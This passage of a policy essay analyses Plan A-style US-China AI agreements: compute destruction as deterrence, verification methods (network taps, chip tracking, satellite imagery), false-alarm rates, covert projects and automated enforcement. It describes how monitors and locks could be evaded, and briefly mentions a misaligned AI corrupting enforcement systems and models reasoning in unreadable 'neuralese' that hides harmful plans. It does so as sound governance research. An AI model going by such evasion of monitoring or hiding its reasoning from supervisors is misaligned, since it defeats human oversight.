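Good enough verification, which a reader of Forethought's essay thought would solve most of these problems, could bring p close to 1, and an early warning would raise r. But verification would not reduce L, so a government could know exactly what its rival was doing and still decide that the losses from stopping it would be too great.

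### Kokotajlo's defence of a high price

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the huge cost of destruction is intentional. If destroying a rival's data centres were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs or a failed trade deal. Kokotajlo wants them to do it only to prevent something even worse, such as a rival's bid to disempower them. They would handle lesser disputes with ordinary diplomatic tools, such as trade restrictions or withholding an invitation to the Olympics. Other countries would stop the most frightening projects, while mildly worrying ones would go ahead.

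When pressed on whether governments would really destroy the data centres, Kokotajlo described a case in which they might not. Several years into the deal, a new American president favours faster AI development. Researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unsure, but they think things will probably turn out well and are "too chicken to blow up the data centres". The United States judges that they won't carry out their threat and goes ahead.

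Kokotajlo still prefers this outcome to today's race, because researchers would have had years to improve safety and outsiders could have examined the companies' arguments. He argues that other countries would destroy the chips if they expected the United States to conquer them, so their restraint implies that they consider the danger fairly small. But a fairly small chance of disaster can still be far too high, and with the 2035 figures in the lower row, a government that saw a 15 percent risk would hold back even if destruction were sure to work. Kokotajlo also says he worries most about regulators approving something dangerous by mistake, and a foreign government could make the same mistake.

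A state that hoped to capture the chips might be more willing to send troops, and the owner would then destroy the chips itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts that if the sites were farther from the rival, one side would be more likely to fight for them and keep them, or neither side would bother to destroy them. The temptation to seize chips therefore makes enforcement more believable, but it also gives a state a reason to send troops when nobody has cheated.

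### Who would gain from destruction

The losses would be unequal. Under Plan A, in 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the active compute, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. But the compute in cold storage is divided as it was before the deal, with 12 percent for other countries and ten times as much for the United States as for China. Forethought points out that carrying out MACD would therefore reduce China from roughly half of America's compute to a tenth.

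The next table converts these shares into quantities, using the scenario's 60 billion H100-equivalents of active compute in 2034 and assuming that cold storage holds the roughly 280 million that existed in 2029.

| | Active compute before | Left if only the United States and China lose their chips | Left if every country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 billion | 224 million | 224 million |
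| China | 12 billion | 22 million | 22 million |
| Other countries | 27 billion | 27 billion | 34 million |

Each power would lose at least about 99 percent of its compute. If the exchange spared third countries, they would together have about 120 times as much compute as the United States had left. Neither power would want to punish the other if that would be the result, so the arrangement has to cover third countries' chips too, which makes it harder to carry out.

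If every country lost its active chips, the United States would be poorer but further ahead of China. An American threat to punish Chinese cheating is therefore easier to believe than a Chinese threat to punish American cheating. China would have to wreck its own economy and fall further behind to punish the United States, which might already have copied out the results it wanted.

Negotiators could reduce this imbalance by dividing cold storage in the same proportions as active compute, about 64 to 36 between the United States and China. But the American share is meant to assure Washington that it can return to its old lead if the deal fails. Plan A's split of cold storage therefore makes the deal easier for the United States to accept but makes China less willing to enforce it.

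But the plan helps China before any breakdown. China's share of compute rises, and its developers catch up in software because companies must publish their algorithms. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today. Even after destruction, it would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. If China then increased its compute fivefold each year and the United States threefold, the American lead of ten to one would disappear in about four and a half years.

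Davidson thinks a decisive strategic advantage for China would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Chinese leaders would presumably worry more about the years in which the United States had ten times their compute.

### Destroying chips for other reasons

A government might also start the destruction even if nobody had cheated. The July 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this possibility about China, which might depend less on chips and come out ahead.

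Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and that 60 percent of American output depends on the chips but only 30 percent of Chinese output does. If both countries' chips are destroyed, the United States has 40 left and China has 56. China's economy has shrunk, but it is now 40 percent larger than the American one instead of 20 percent smaller. A government that expected a war over Taiwan might accept that trade.

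The United States could be tempted too, because destruction would restore its tenfold lead in compute. If American leaders saw China catching up and cared mainly about AI, they might want to end the deal while cold storage still favoured them. Each power could therefore expect to gain, the United States in compute and China in economic output. After the chips were destroyed, at least one power would probably turn out to have been wrong about which mattered more.

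The heavy losses Kokotajlo describes deter such opportunism only if they fall on the side that starts the destruction. They also offer little protection against an erratic leader. The critique suggests that China might refuse to sign for fear that an unstable American president would destroy its data centres over an unrelated dispute. The plan itself also links the chips to other conflicts, since Kokotajlo lists a war over Taiwan among the ways the deal could break down and set off the destruction.

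Reducing the losses from destruction would have mixed effects. Plan A suggests putting more useful things in cold storage, such as the weights of safe but inefficient models, and many chips with a safe model's weights built into the hardware. These chips could keep hospitals and factories running but could not train a new model. A victim that had them would lose less by punishing a violation, so its threat to do so would be more credible. But a government looking for an excuse to destroy its rival's compute would also have less to lose.

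### No launch to detect

Nuclear deterrence benefits from the fact that a missile launch is unmistakable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the United States and Russia can both detect launches, and each knows that the other can. It also describes a hypothetical case in which the only sign of an attack is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles might have been launched. AI is closer to the hypothetical case, because even if monitors show exactly which program is running, specialists can still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

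Leaders who understood this would expect MACD to be less likely to stop a dangerous project and more likely to be triggered for some unrelated reason. Both expectations would make them less willing to sign.

The critic's other main complaint is that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. Governments would ban whatever a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, thought unsafe. The critic thinks the agreement would keep the parties well informed when they fight but would not reduce what they have to fight over, as real agreements do.

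Kokotajlo replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best, since even a loose deal would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that this lack of structure would keep governments from accepting the plan, then raised the points about missile launches and unrelated triggers. Kokotajlo did not respond to those two points in the discussion. He is right that governments would know more with public research logs than they do today. But no treaty today lets governments destroy most of each other's economies, so a misjudgement would do more damage under Plan A.

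### Smaller steps

A government unwilling to destroy every data centre at once might still be willing to hit one as a warning, then a tenth of them, and then the rest. The other side might respond in kind. Each step would do little enough damage to the victim that the threat to take it would be believable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly in advance, and such a ladder could be written into a treaty.

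Partial destruction works less well as compute grows. The AI Futures Project's rule is that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times slower. The table shows how long the explosion would take after strikes of different sizes.

| Share of the violator's chips destroyed | Explosion in 2033 | Explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Half | 24 days | 23 hours |
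| 90 percent | 73 days | 70 hours |

In 2033, destroying half the chips would give diplomats an extra nine days, and destroying 90 percent would give them about two months. In 2040, even destroying 90 percent would delay the explosion by little more than two days. A violator that expected only a warning strike at first might also accept the damage and continue.

A state could also limit the damage by sparing the chip factories and robots. The violator would lose much less, but it could replace its data centres in about five months at the growth rates of the early 2030s. That might be long enough to negotiate a new agreement, but not to keep a determined violator from developing superintelligence.

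The mildest step is to stop sending continue messages. If a government cannot decide, the messages run out and the chips stop, so indecision no longer helps the violator. A one-day halt on both sides in 2035 would cost each country about 0.2 percent of a year's output. Leaders could order such a halt on evidence far too weak to justify destruction. But a violator that had secretly disabled the locks would keep running its chips, and the victim would again have to choose whether to carry out the destruction, with less time left.

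### Rules for settling disputes

Friedman recommends building cooperation gradually, starting with narrow obligations, concessions either side can reverse, third-party dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. He warns that both governments would still have to trust whoever judged the evidence. The critic thinks this is why Plan A lacks a procedure. Any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give another country the deciding vote. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan takes the absence of a global central planner as a constraint, and that its deal would not create one.

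The Cold War offers a partial model for handling disputes over compliance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission to discuss compliance with their treaty on missile defence. In 1983 the Americans found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. It could tolerate a six-year dispute because one unfinished radar could not decide the Cold War, but a dispute over AI might have to be settled in days.

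The critic cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as a working procedure, but it also shows how a powerful member can disable one. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019.

The United States and China could agree that if either objected to a new method, both would suspend it without first settling who was right. The suspension could last, say, 90 days while experts from both countries tested the method. The scenario's dispute over AI that learns on the job ended similarly, with each country agreeing to a ban if the other adopted one too. A yearly limit on objections would make it harder for one side to stall the other's research indefinitely. The two countries might still disagree after the 90 days, but they would have had time to look for a compromise, and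 a country that kept using the method during the suspension would have clearly broken a rule.

A withdrawal period would also distinguish a government that wanted to leave the agreement from one that was cheating. If a government had to give a year's notice and keep its chips monitored, both sides could use the year to reduce their active stocks to the level of cold storage. Without that reduction, the notice would only delay the decision about whether to destroy the chips.

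A simpler ban would leave less to argue about because governments would have fewer new methods to judge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes such a ban, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. Kokotajlo himself says that people who are really afraid of mistakes by regulators should prefer a complete shutdown.

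### Leaving the decision to machines

In Forethought's essay, Davidson suggests a more drastic remedy for hesitation. As the compute overhang grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. A potential cheater could no longer hope that the victim would hesitate, so in theory the systems would never have to attack.

The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. It could pass on orders to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Davidson's system would instead overrule leaders who were alive but reluctant to act.

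False alarms are the main danger. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. In both cases people doubted the warnings and had a little time to think.

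An automated system would need an extremely low error rate. If it checked 1,000 data centres every hour, it would make nearly 9 million checks a year. At one false alarm per 100 million checks, it would have about an 8 percent chance of wrongly destroying a country's compute in any year, and about 58 percent over ten years. If the yearly chance of a real violation were 2 percent, only about one alarm in five would be genuine. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion would cut the ten-year risk to about 8 percent, but nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing, especially against an opponent trying to fool the system.

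Some country might well expect to gain from mutual destruction, and it could fake a violation to trigger its rival's automated system. A terrorist group could try the same. If both countries had automated systems, the second would probably respond to the first within minutes, before anyone could explain the mistake. Friedman fears that exposed data centres would encourage rapid destruction during a false alarm. Automation would also remove the people who might prevent it.

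The system would need to be a very capable AI, since recognising a dangerous training method takes expert judgement. Governments would be giving it control of missiles under a deal that exists partly because they do not yet trust such AI. If a misaligned AI caused the violation, it might also have corrupted the system meant to stop it. Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in major military actions, and the proposal would conflict with that too.

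Governments could automate only the reversible step. Software could stop sending continue messages as soon as the monitors reported a serious problem, and leaders would decide whether to resume them or send missiles. At the error rate of one in 100 million, each side would lose a day's work to a false alarm about once in eleven years. The system would be useful against a violator whose locks still worked. If the violator had disabled its locks, leaders in 2040 would have at most 14 hours to decide whether to destroy most of their own economy.

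## Detecting a violation before it succeeds

A government that wants to stop a violation has to notice it, decide what to do, and disable enough chips before the violator reaches a decisive capability. The condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < breakout time

The clock starts when the violation starts, not when an alarm sounds. The table gives worst-case times for three arrangements.

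| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Disable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit every three months, and diplomats negotiate a shutdown | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| Monitors report daily, leaders investigate, and authorisations run out | 1 day | 4 days | 1 day | 6 days |
| Monitors report at once, and software stops renewing authorisations | 10 minutes | None | 6 hours | About 6 hours |

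If breakout takes a year, even the first arrangement leaves seven months to spare. If it takes two weeks, only the second and third are fast enough. If it takes a day, only the third is fast enough, and it leaves people no time to confirm that the alarm is real. The third arrangement also fails if the violator has disabled the locks.

Nobody knows the true breakout time, so a cautious government would plan for the shortest time it considers plausible and allow for the possibility that the violator seizes chips. The six-day arrangement would stop a violator that needed ten days, but not one that first doubled its stock by capturing running chips, because it would then need only five.

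### Checking declared chips and finding hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that each declared use of chips is real and permitted, and that there are no large undeclared uses. A developer might lie about which program it ran, or truthfully declare a program that breaks the rules. It might also run secret work in a known data centre or build a secret one. A cheater will choose whichever violation is easiest to hide, so if inspectors would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of hidden data centres, they should expect to catch only about 40 percent of cheaters.

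The study proposes six layers of verification, any of which might eventually do both tasks:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps, which copy data passing between machines
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, but the researchers expect that a determined state could get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them.

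Their study's criteria for judging each method include effectiveness, false alarms, cost and set-up time, but not how quickly it would detect a violation. They also define large-scale use as the work that thousands of advanced chips could do over several months. Five thousand chips running for 90 days do 450,000 chip-days of work. A cluster of a million chips could do that in about 11 hours, so a method that reliably detected this amount of work could still detect it too late.

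### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

Random visits are less useful against a fast violation. If each site has a 5 percent chance of a visit in any week, inspectors have a 93 percent chance of reaching a cheater's site within a year, but only a 10 percent chance within two weeks.

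To find chips that a state never declared, inspectors can follow the supply chain from the few factories that make them. TSMC's factories make about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture until destruction. Chips already sold would be harder to check this way.

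Export controls give some idea of how well such tracing works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting on a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in the company's equipment. The comparison did not show where the other 50,000 or so chips were or prove that anyone had smuggled them. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that only about a quarter of diverted compute has been discovered, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. Inspectors inside the factories should do better, but a government trying to hide chips would be a stronger opponent than a smuggler.

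Another approach is to track chips electronically. Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips* relays a Reuters report that American authorities put location trackers in some shipments. Once chips are installed, a trusted computer could send each one a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine. Even if the reply came from the chip itself, it would not show what the chip was being used for.

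Satellite images help find large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Coverage*, an earlier database covered 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in clusters in early 2025, and its coverage of Chinese companies was especially poor. The newer database still consists mostly of American sites, where permits for generators and buildings are often online. China can therefore find American data centres more easily than the United States can find Chinese ones.

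Images can also correct official accounts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found that announcements and permits did not match what was on the ground at sites in Ajman, in the Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. But images can mislead too. Epoch AI once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts after mistaking one kind of cooler for another, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Images can reveal construction months before a site opens, but they would not show that a running data centre had switched to forbidden work.

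### Watching what the chips do

A chip with the right security features could sign a record of every program it ran. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's relevant security technology in 2024. Engineers often cannot fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s instead would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

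Devices outside the chips are easier to add to existing data centres. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 draft, Naci Cankaya describes how foreign inspectors could check work without seeing the owner's secrets:

- Network taps turn the data passing between machines into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
- The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
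- The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data.
- Computers in an isolated room check the data, re-running some of the work, and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months from existing parts. Random checks would deter a cheater if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeded the expected gain. This works for slow violations, but a state that expects to dominate its rivals within two weeks has little reason to fear discovery after that.

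Network taps are cheapest at the edge of a data centre, on its links to the outside world. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping these links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's upfront price. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, that is less than $4 million per gigawatt. These taps could detect someone sending model weights out, but not a secret training run that stayed inside the building. Taps between the chips could detect the training run, but they would have to handle far more traffic, and the most thorough versions would require new networking hardware.

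Power meters and similar sensors could show that a cluster was doing more computation than its owner claimed. But their precision is limited. If their readings were accurate only to within 3 percent, a state with a million chips could hide the work of 30,000 of them.

Staff can report violations without any new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each member of a team that size had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a loyal team of 20, it would be 18 percent. Secret projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

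A rule that a data centre may only run existing models may be easier to check than a detailed list of permitted training methods. Running a model needs fewer fast connections than training one, so the owner could remove some of the cables between groups of chips, and inspectors could look for new ones. If anyone who broke the rule or seized the chips needed three days to reconnect them, other governments would have three more days to respond. Power readings may also distinguish training from running a model, but they are too coarse to show which model is running. A permitted model could still do forbidden AI research or produce training data for its successor.

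### How soon verification could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that inspectors would have to check even secret military uses of AI. It still concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though they could not when the study was written. The scheme needs specialised devices in each data centre and a shared data centre whose equipment both sides have checked.

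They were less confident about detecting and responding to emergencies involving computation, which is closer to what a crisis would require. They rated an agreement to do this unverifiable in 2025 and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work.

Engineers have since begun to build some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for re-running work, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on ways to wipe chips' memory, which could help remove hidden programs. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitors to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these monitors and publishes both the failures and the successes.

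Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years. That seems plausible for a first version, but less so for equipment that two hostile governments would trust across millions of chips, since the known tests cover only a few racks. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least show early on which devices each side refused to allow.

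### Could inspectors locate 98.5 percent of the chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that, under Plan A, the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace chips held elsewhere through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5 percent might supply a covert AI project, hidden from the other parties to the agreement.

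The size of that gap depends on whether it is measured against China's chips or the world's. Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under inspection. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the group's own analysis that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. China had about 14 percent of that compute in 2025, so the upper estimate amounts to about a tenth of its own chips. The United States could hide as many by diverting only about 2 percent of its stock.

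Smuggling data can roughly test the estimate. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the 1.5 percent. China could declare these chips under a deal, but the United States would not know how many to expect. If China had 1.6 million smuggled chips and declared only 290,000, both numbers would fall within Epoch AI's range, and 1.3 million chips would stay hidden. That is close to the AI Futures Project's middle estimate of 1.5 million for a covert project.

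These 1.3 million chips would be less than half a percent of the roughly 280 million that the scenario implies for 2029. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore possible only if governments track newer chips much better than they tracked the old ones. If 3 percent of all chips still went missing, the hidden stock in 2029 could exceed 8 million.

Control of new production matters even more later. If 0.1 percent of the scenario's 60 billion H100-equivalents escaped inspection in 2034, a covert project would have 60 million, which is 40 times the original middle estimate.

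### Would a covert project need more than a decade?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the missing 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage. At 40 percent utilisation, 1.5 million H100s could do 10^27 operations in 19 days, 10^28 in about six months and 10^29 in just over five years. They would take a decade if a decisive system required about 2 × 10^29 operations, nearly 2,000 times as many as the 10^26 training run in the earlier example. Nobody knows whether it would require that many, but the figure may be realistic if it includes all the experiments and AI labour needed to invent the system.

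The claim is also very sensitive to progress in algorithms. If the project's algorithms became twice as efficient each year, it would finish ten years' work in about three. A reply in *Additional research for Plan A* gives this as the reason the scenario restrains algorithms and lets compute grow, since ideas can spread to a covert project but chips cannot. The group behind the plan says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. It also thinks such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after an intelligence explosion was well under way.

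In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic expects researchers to find and publish a far more efficient way for AI to learn, perhaps on modest hardware. Another participant points out that if both governments had such a method, each could secretly run superintelligence on chips the other had not found. The claim of a decade would then be badly wrong, even if inspectors had located 98.5 percent of the chips.

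Without such a breakthrough, even three years would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a good chance of finding the project. But the project could use its hidden chips only to develop and test a forbidden method, then run that method on chips the government seized abroad or took back from monitoring. If 1.5 million chips could do the work in six months, a hundred times as many could do it in about two days, assuming they worked equally efficiently. A small covert project could thus prepare for a very fast breakout.

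### Monitoring and seizure

Monitoring mainly shortens the time it takes to detect a violation. If soldiers occupied a data centre, cameras would show them, and taps and sensors would stop sending data or record unfamiliar work. The owner and its rival could both know within minutes. They could learn just as quickly that a government had switched civilian chips to a secret project.

Monitors cannot stop a state from expelling the inspectors, unplugging the devices and keeping the chips, as North Korea did with its reactor. In the earlier training example, if a state did this with 100,000 H100s, its rivals would know on the first day and have four weeks to act, or three days if it had a million H100s. Good monitoring may even encourage open breaches, because a state that expects inspectors to catch secret cheating has more reason to prepare for a quick, open breakout instead.

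If the monitors were linked to locks on the chips, an alarm would shut the chips down immediately. But Baker and colleagues warn that a hostile government could abuse such a mechanism, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of it.

### When transparency helps an attacker

An inspector's list of data centres can also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this danger but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Those lists did not make a disarming attack possible, because both countries kept the positions of their submarines at sea secret. But a complete list of chips would leave no such hidden reserve.

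Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each, and the attacker can find 46 of its rival's units without a list of sites. If it captures half of those in working order, it leads by 123 to 77. With a full list, it could capture half of the rival's stock and lead by 150 to 50. The attacker would also learn from the list which sites had the most useful chips and enough power to run them, which matters more for capture than for bombing.

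A state could reduce this risk by depositing an encrypted list of its chips' locations and unlocking only the entries that inspectors picked at random. Inspectors could then check the count without getting a full map. But mutually assured compute destruction requires each side to know where nearly all the other's chips are. Combining the two would make either verification or destruction less complete.

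Baker and colleagues note that, without strong precautions, a government might build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into the monitors. They recommend simple, identical designs that both sides have examined, inspections of random samples, and strict limits on what the devices can send out. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, because a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less safe. That fear is reasonable when a rival could use the information to seize the chips.

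### False alarms

Most alarms will be false if real violations are rare. Suppose monitors cover 500 data centres, each of which produces one false alarm every ten years. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance of a real violation somewhere in any year, and that monitors catch 95 percent of real violations. There would then be an average of 50 false alarms and 0.019 real ones a year, so about one alarm in 2,600 would be genuine.

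Independent checks help a great deal. The table assumes each further check confirms 95 percent of real violations but only 1 percent of false alarms.

| Evidence | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 50 | 0.019 | 0.04% |
| One further check agrees | 0.5 | 0.018 | 3.5% |
| Two further checks agree | 0.005 | 0.017 | 77% |

Leaders might act before the stage shown in the third row. In the earlier example for 2032, a government that feared a rival's success five times as much as losing its own economy would destroy the chips once the probability that an alarm was real reached 4 percent. After one further check, more than 96 percent of such alarms would still be false, but the government would be close to acting.

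The checks may also fail together. A single power fault could disable the taps, sensors and cameras, so losing all three at once would be weak evidence of a violation. A crisis makes a real violation more likely, which gives leaders good reason to take alarms more seriously. But it may also bring more cyberattacks, delayed inspections and nervous staff, which produce false alarms.

Cankaya describes a similar dilemma in interpreting the results. A mismatched hash might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a single bit. If governments routinely excuse mismatches, cheaters can pass off violations as errors, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends by classifying the mismatch as either error or malice. *What Plan A Cannot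 Verify* adds that someone must still judge whether an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and that leaders may prefer the answer that suits them.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, request a temporary halt, and finally impose partial penalties. This order suits a breakout time of a year. If breakout takes only days, the halt has to come first. Stopping one data centre for a day after each of the 50 false alarms would reduce the data centres' yearly operating time by about 0.03 percent. A violator might refuse to stop, but its refusal would be stronger evidence than the original alarm.

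## Holding fewer chips or placing them in joint custody

Monitors can tell a government within minutes that its rival has taken control of some chips, but the warning is of little use if those chips can finish their work in days. Governments could instead limit the number of chips in the world, so that a captor would need longer to finish the work, or arrange for no single government to control the chips.

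### Freezing the chips and improving the software

Under Plan A, compute grows while governments hold back algorithms. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson instead suggests that governments ban new compute and new chip factories while AI improves slowly through better software. No compute overhang would build up, so if the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be much slower than under Plan A.

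Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips of 2030, and a state doubles its stock by seizing some. If the world's stock had stayed frozen, the explosion would take about 225 days by the scaling rule used for Plan A. If the stock had instead grown until 2040 as in Plan A, the same doubling would cut the time from 14 hours to about 9. Rivals would have time in 225 days to respond, for example by retaking or destroying the captured chips.

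But a slower explosion also gives the captor time to use those chips. If repairs and new cabling took two weeks, chips captured under Plan A in 2033 would come online just as the explosion ended. In a year-long explosion, a two-week delay hardly matters. A freeze on hardware therefore makes seizure less decisive but more practical. It doesn't change the captor's share of the world's chips.

Breakout time would also shrink as software improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would finish the training run in about a day instead of 29 days. Davidson's alternative keeps breakout times long only if governments can also slow software progress.

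Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because governments could change course more easily. If they could not trust the resulting models, they could add chips, although this would take a while. If they started with hardware and mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) did not work, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that much of the economy relied on. This argument is weaker for algorithms, because nobody can recall an algorithm once other countries know it, so a government could not fully undo the software-first approach either.

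Davidson accepts that the main drawback concerns safety. With a fixed stock of chips, developers could not use the very large, readable models that Plan A favours. They would have to get more out of smaller models, and might let them reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. This would make it harder for supervisors to notice a model planning something harmful. Davidson answers that researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe anyway. They would have weaker AI assistants than under Plan A, which would provide very capable AI with readable reasoning, but a breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous.

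New software could also leak to covert projects. To limit this, Davidson suggests improving security, strongly favoring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute, and designing software to run well on the legitimate projects' chips and badly on others. A small covert project could do little with such software. But legitimate clusters would become more tempting to seize, because only they could run the best software efficiently.

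*Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limiting compute instead of algorithms would address Davidson's worry and be easier to enforce. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan thinks heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving.

Another participant gives a hypothetical example of why algorithms are hard to regulate. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its AI becomes subtly more capable. By the time American regulators have talked to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. Governments can find and control chips, factories and lithography machines more reliably. The example supports a limit on compute, but it also suggests a weakness in Davidson's alternative,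 which depends on governments keeping software progress slow.

### A long halt with the chips still in place

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose stopping both kinds of progress, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement of November 2025 bans large training runs and restricts research into better general-purpose algorithms and chip designs. They consider the research limits necessary because, if efficiency tripled each year, 16 chips could after three years do work that once took more than 400, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

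The draft sets these limits on training, measured in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10^22 | Needs no approval |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

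Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Clusters of 16 or fewer could stay outside, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of other clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

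Governments might start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues give the example of 10 days for data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, but they warn that a slower schedule gives states more chances to hide chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, could cap yearly production so that nobody stockpiled chips for a later breakout.

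Consolidation makes chips easier to watch and disable, but it also puts more of them where the host government can retake them all at once. The draft agreement includes rules meant to stop a state from leaving with its chips. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its larger clusters and chip-making equipment abroad to a place the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable under supervision.

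A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to follow this procedure, since it could expel the inspectors and start training. The draft allows remote off switches but does not require them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as kill switches that each side could use on the other's clusters, licences that need several countries' approval, and data centres in third countries. They left these out to keep the draft to minimal deterrence.

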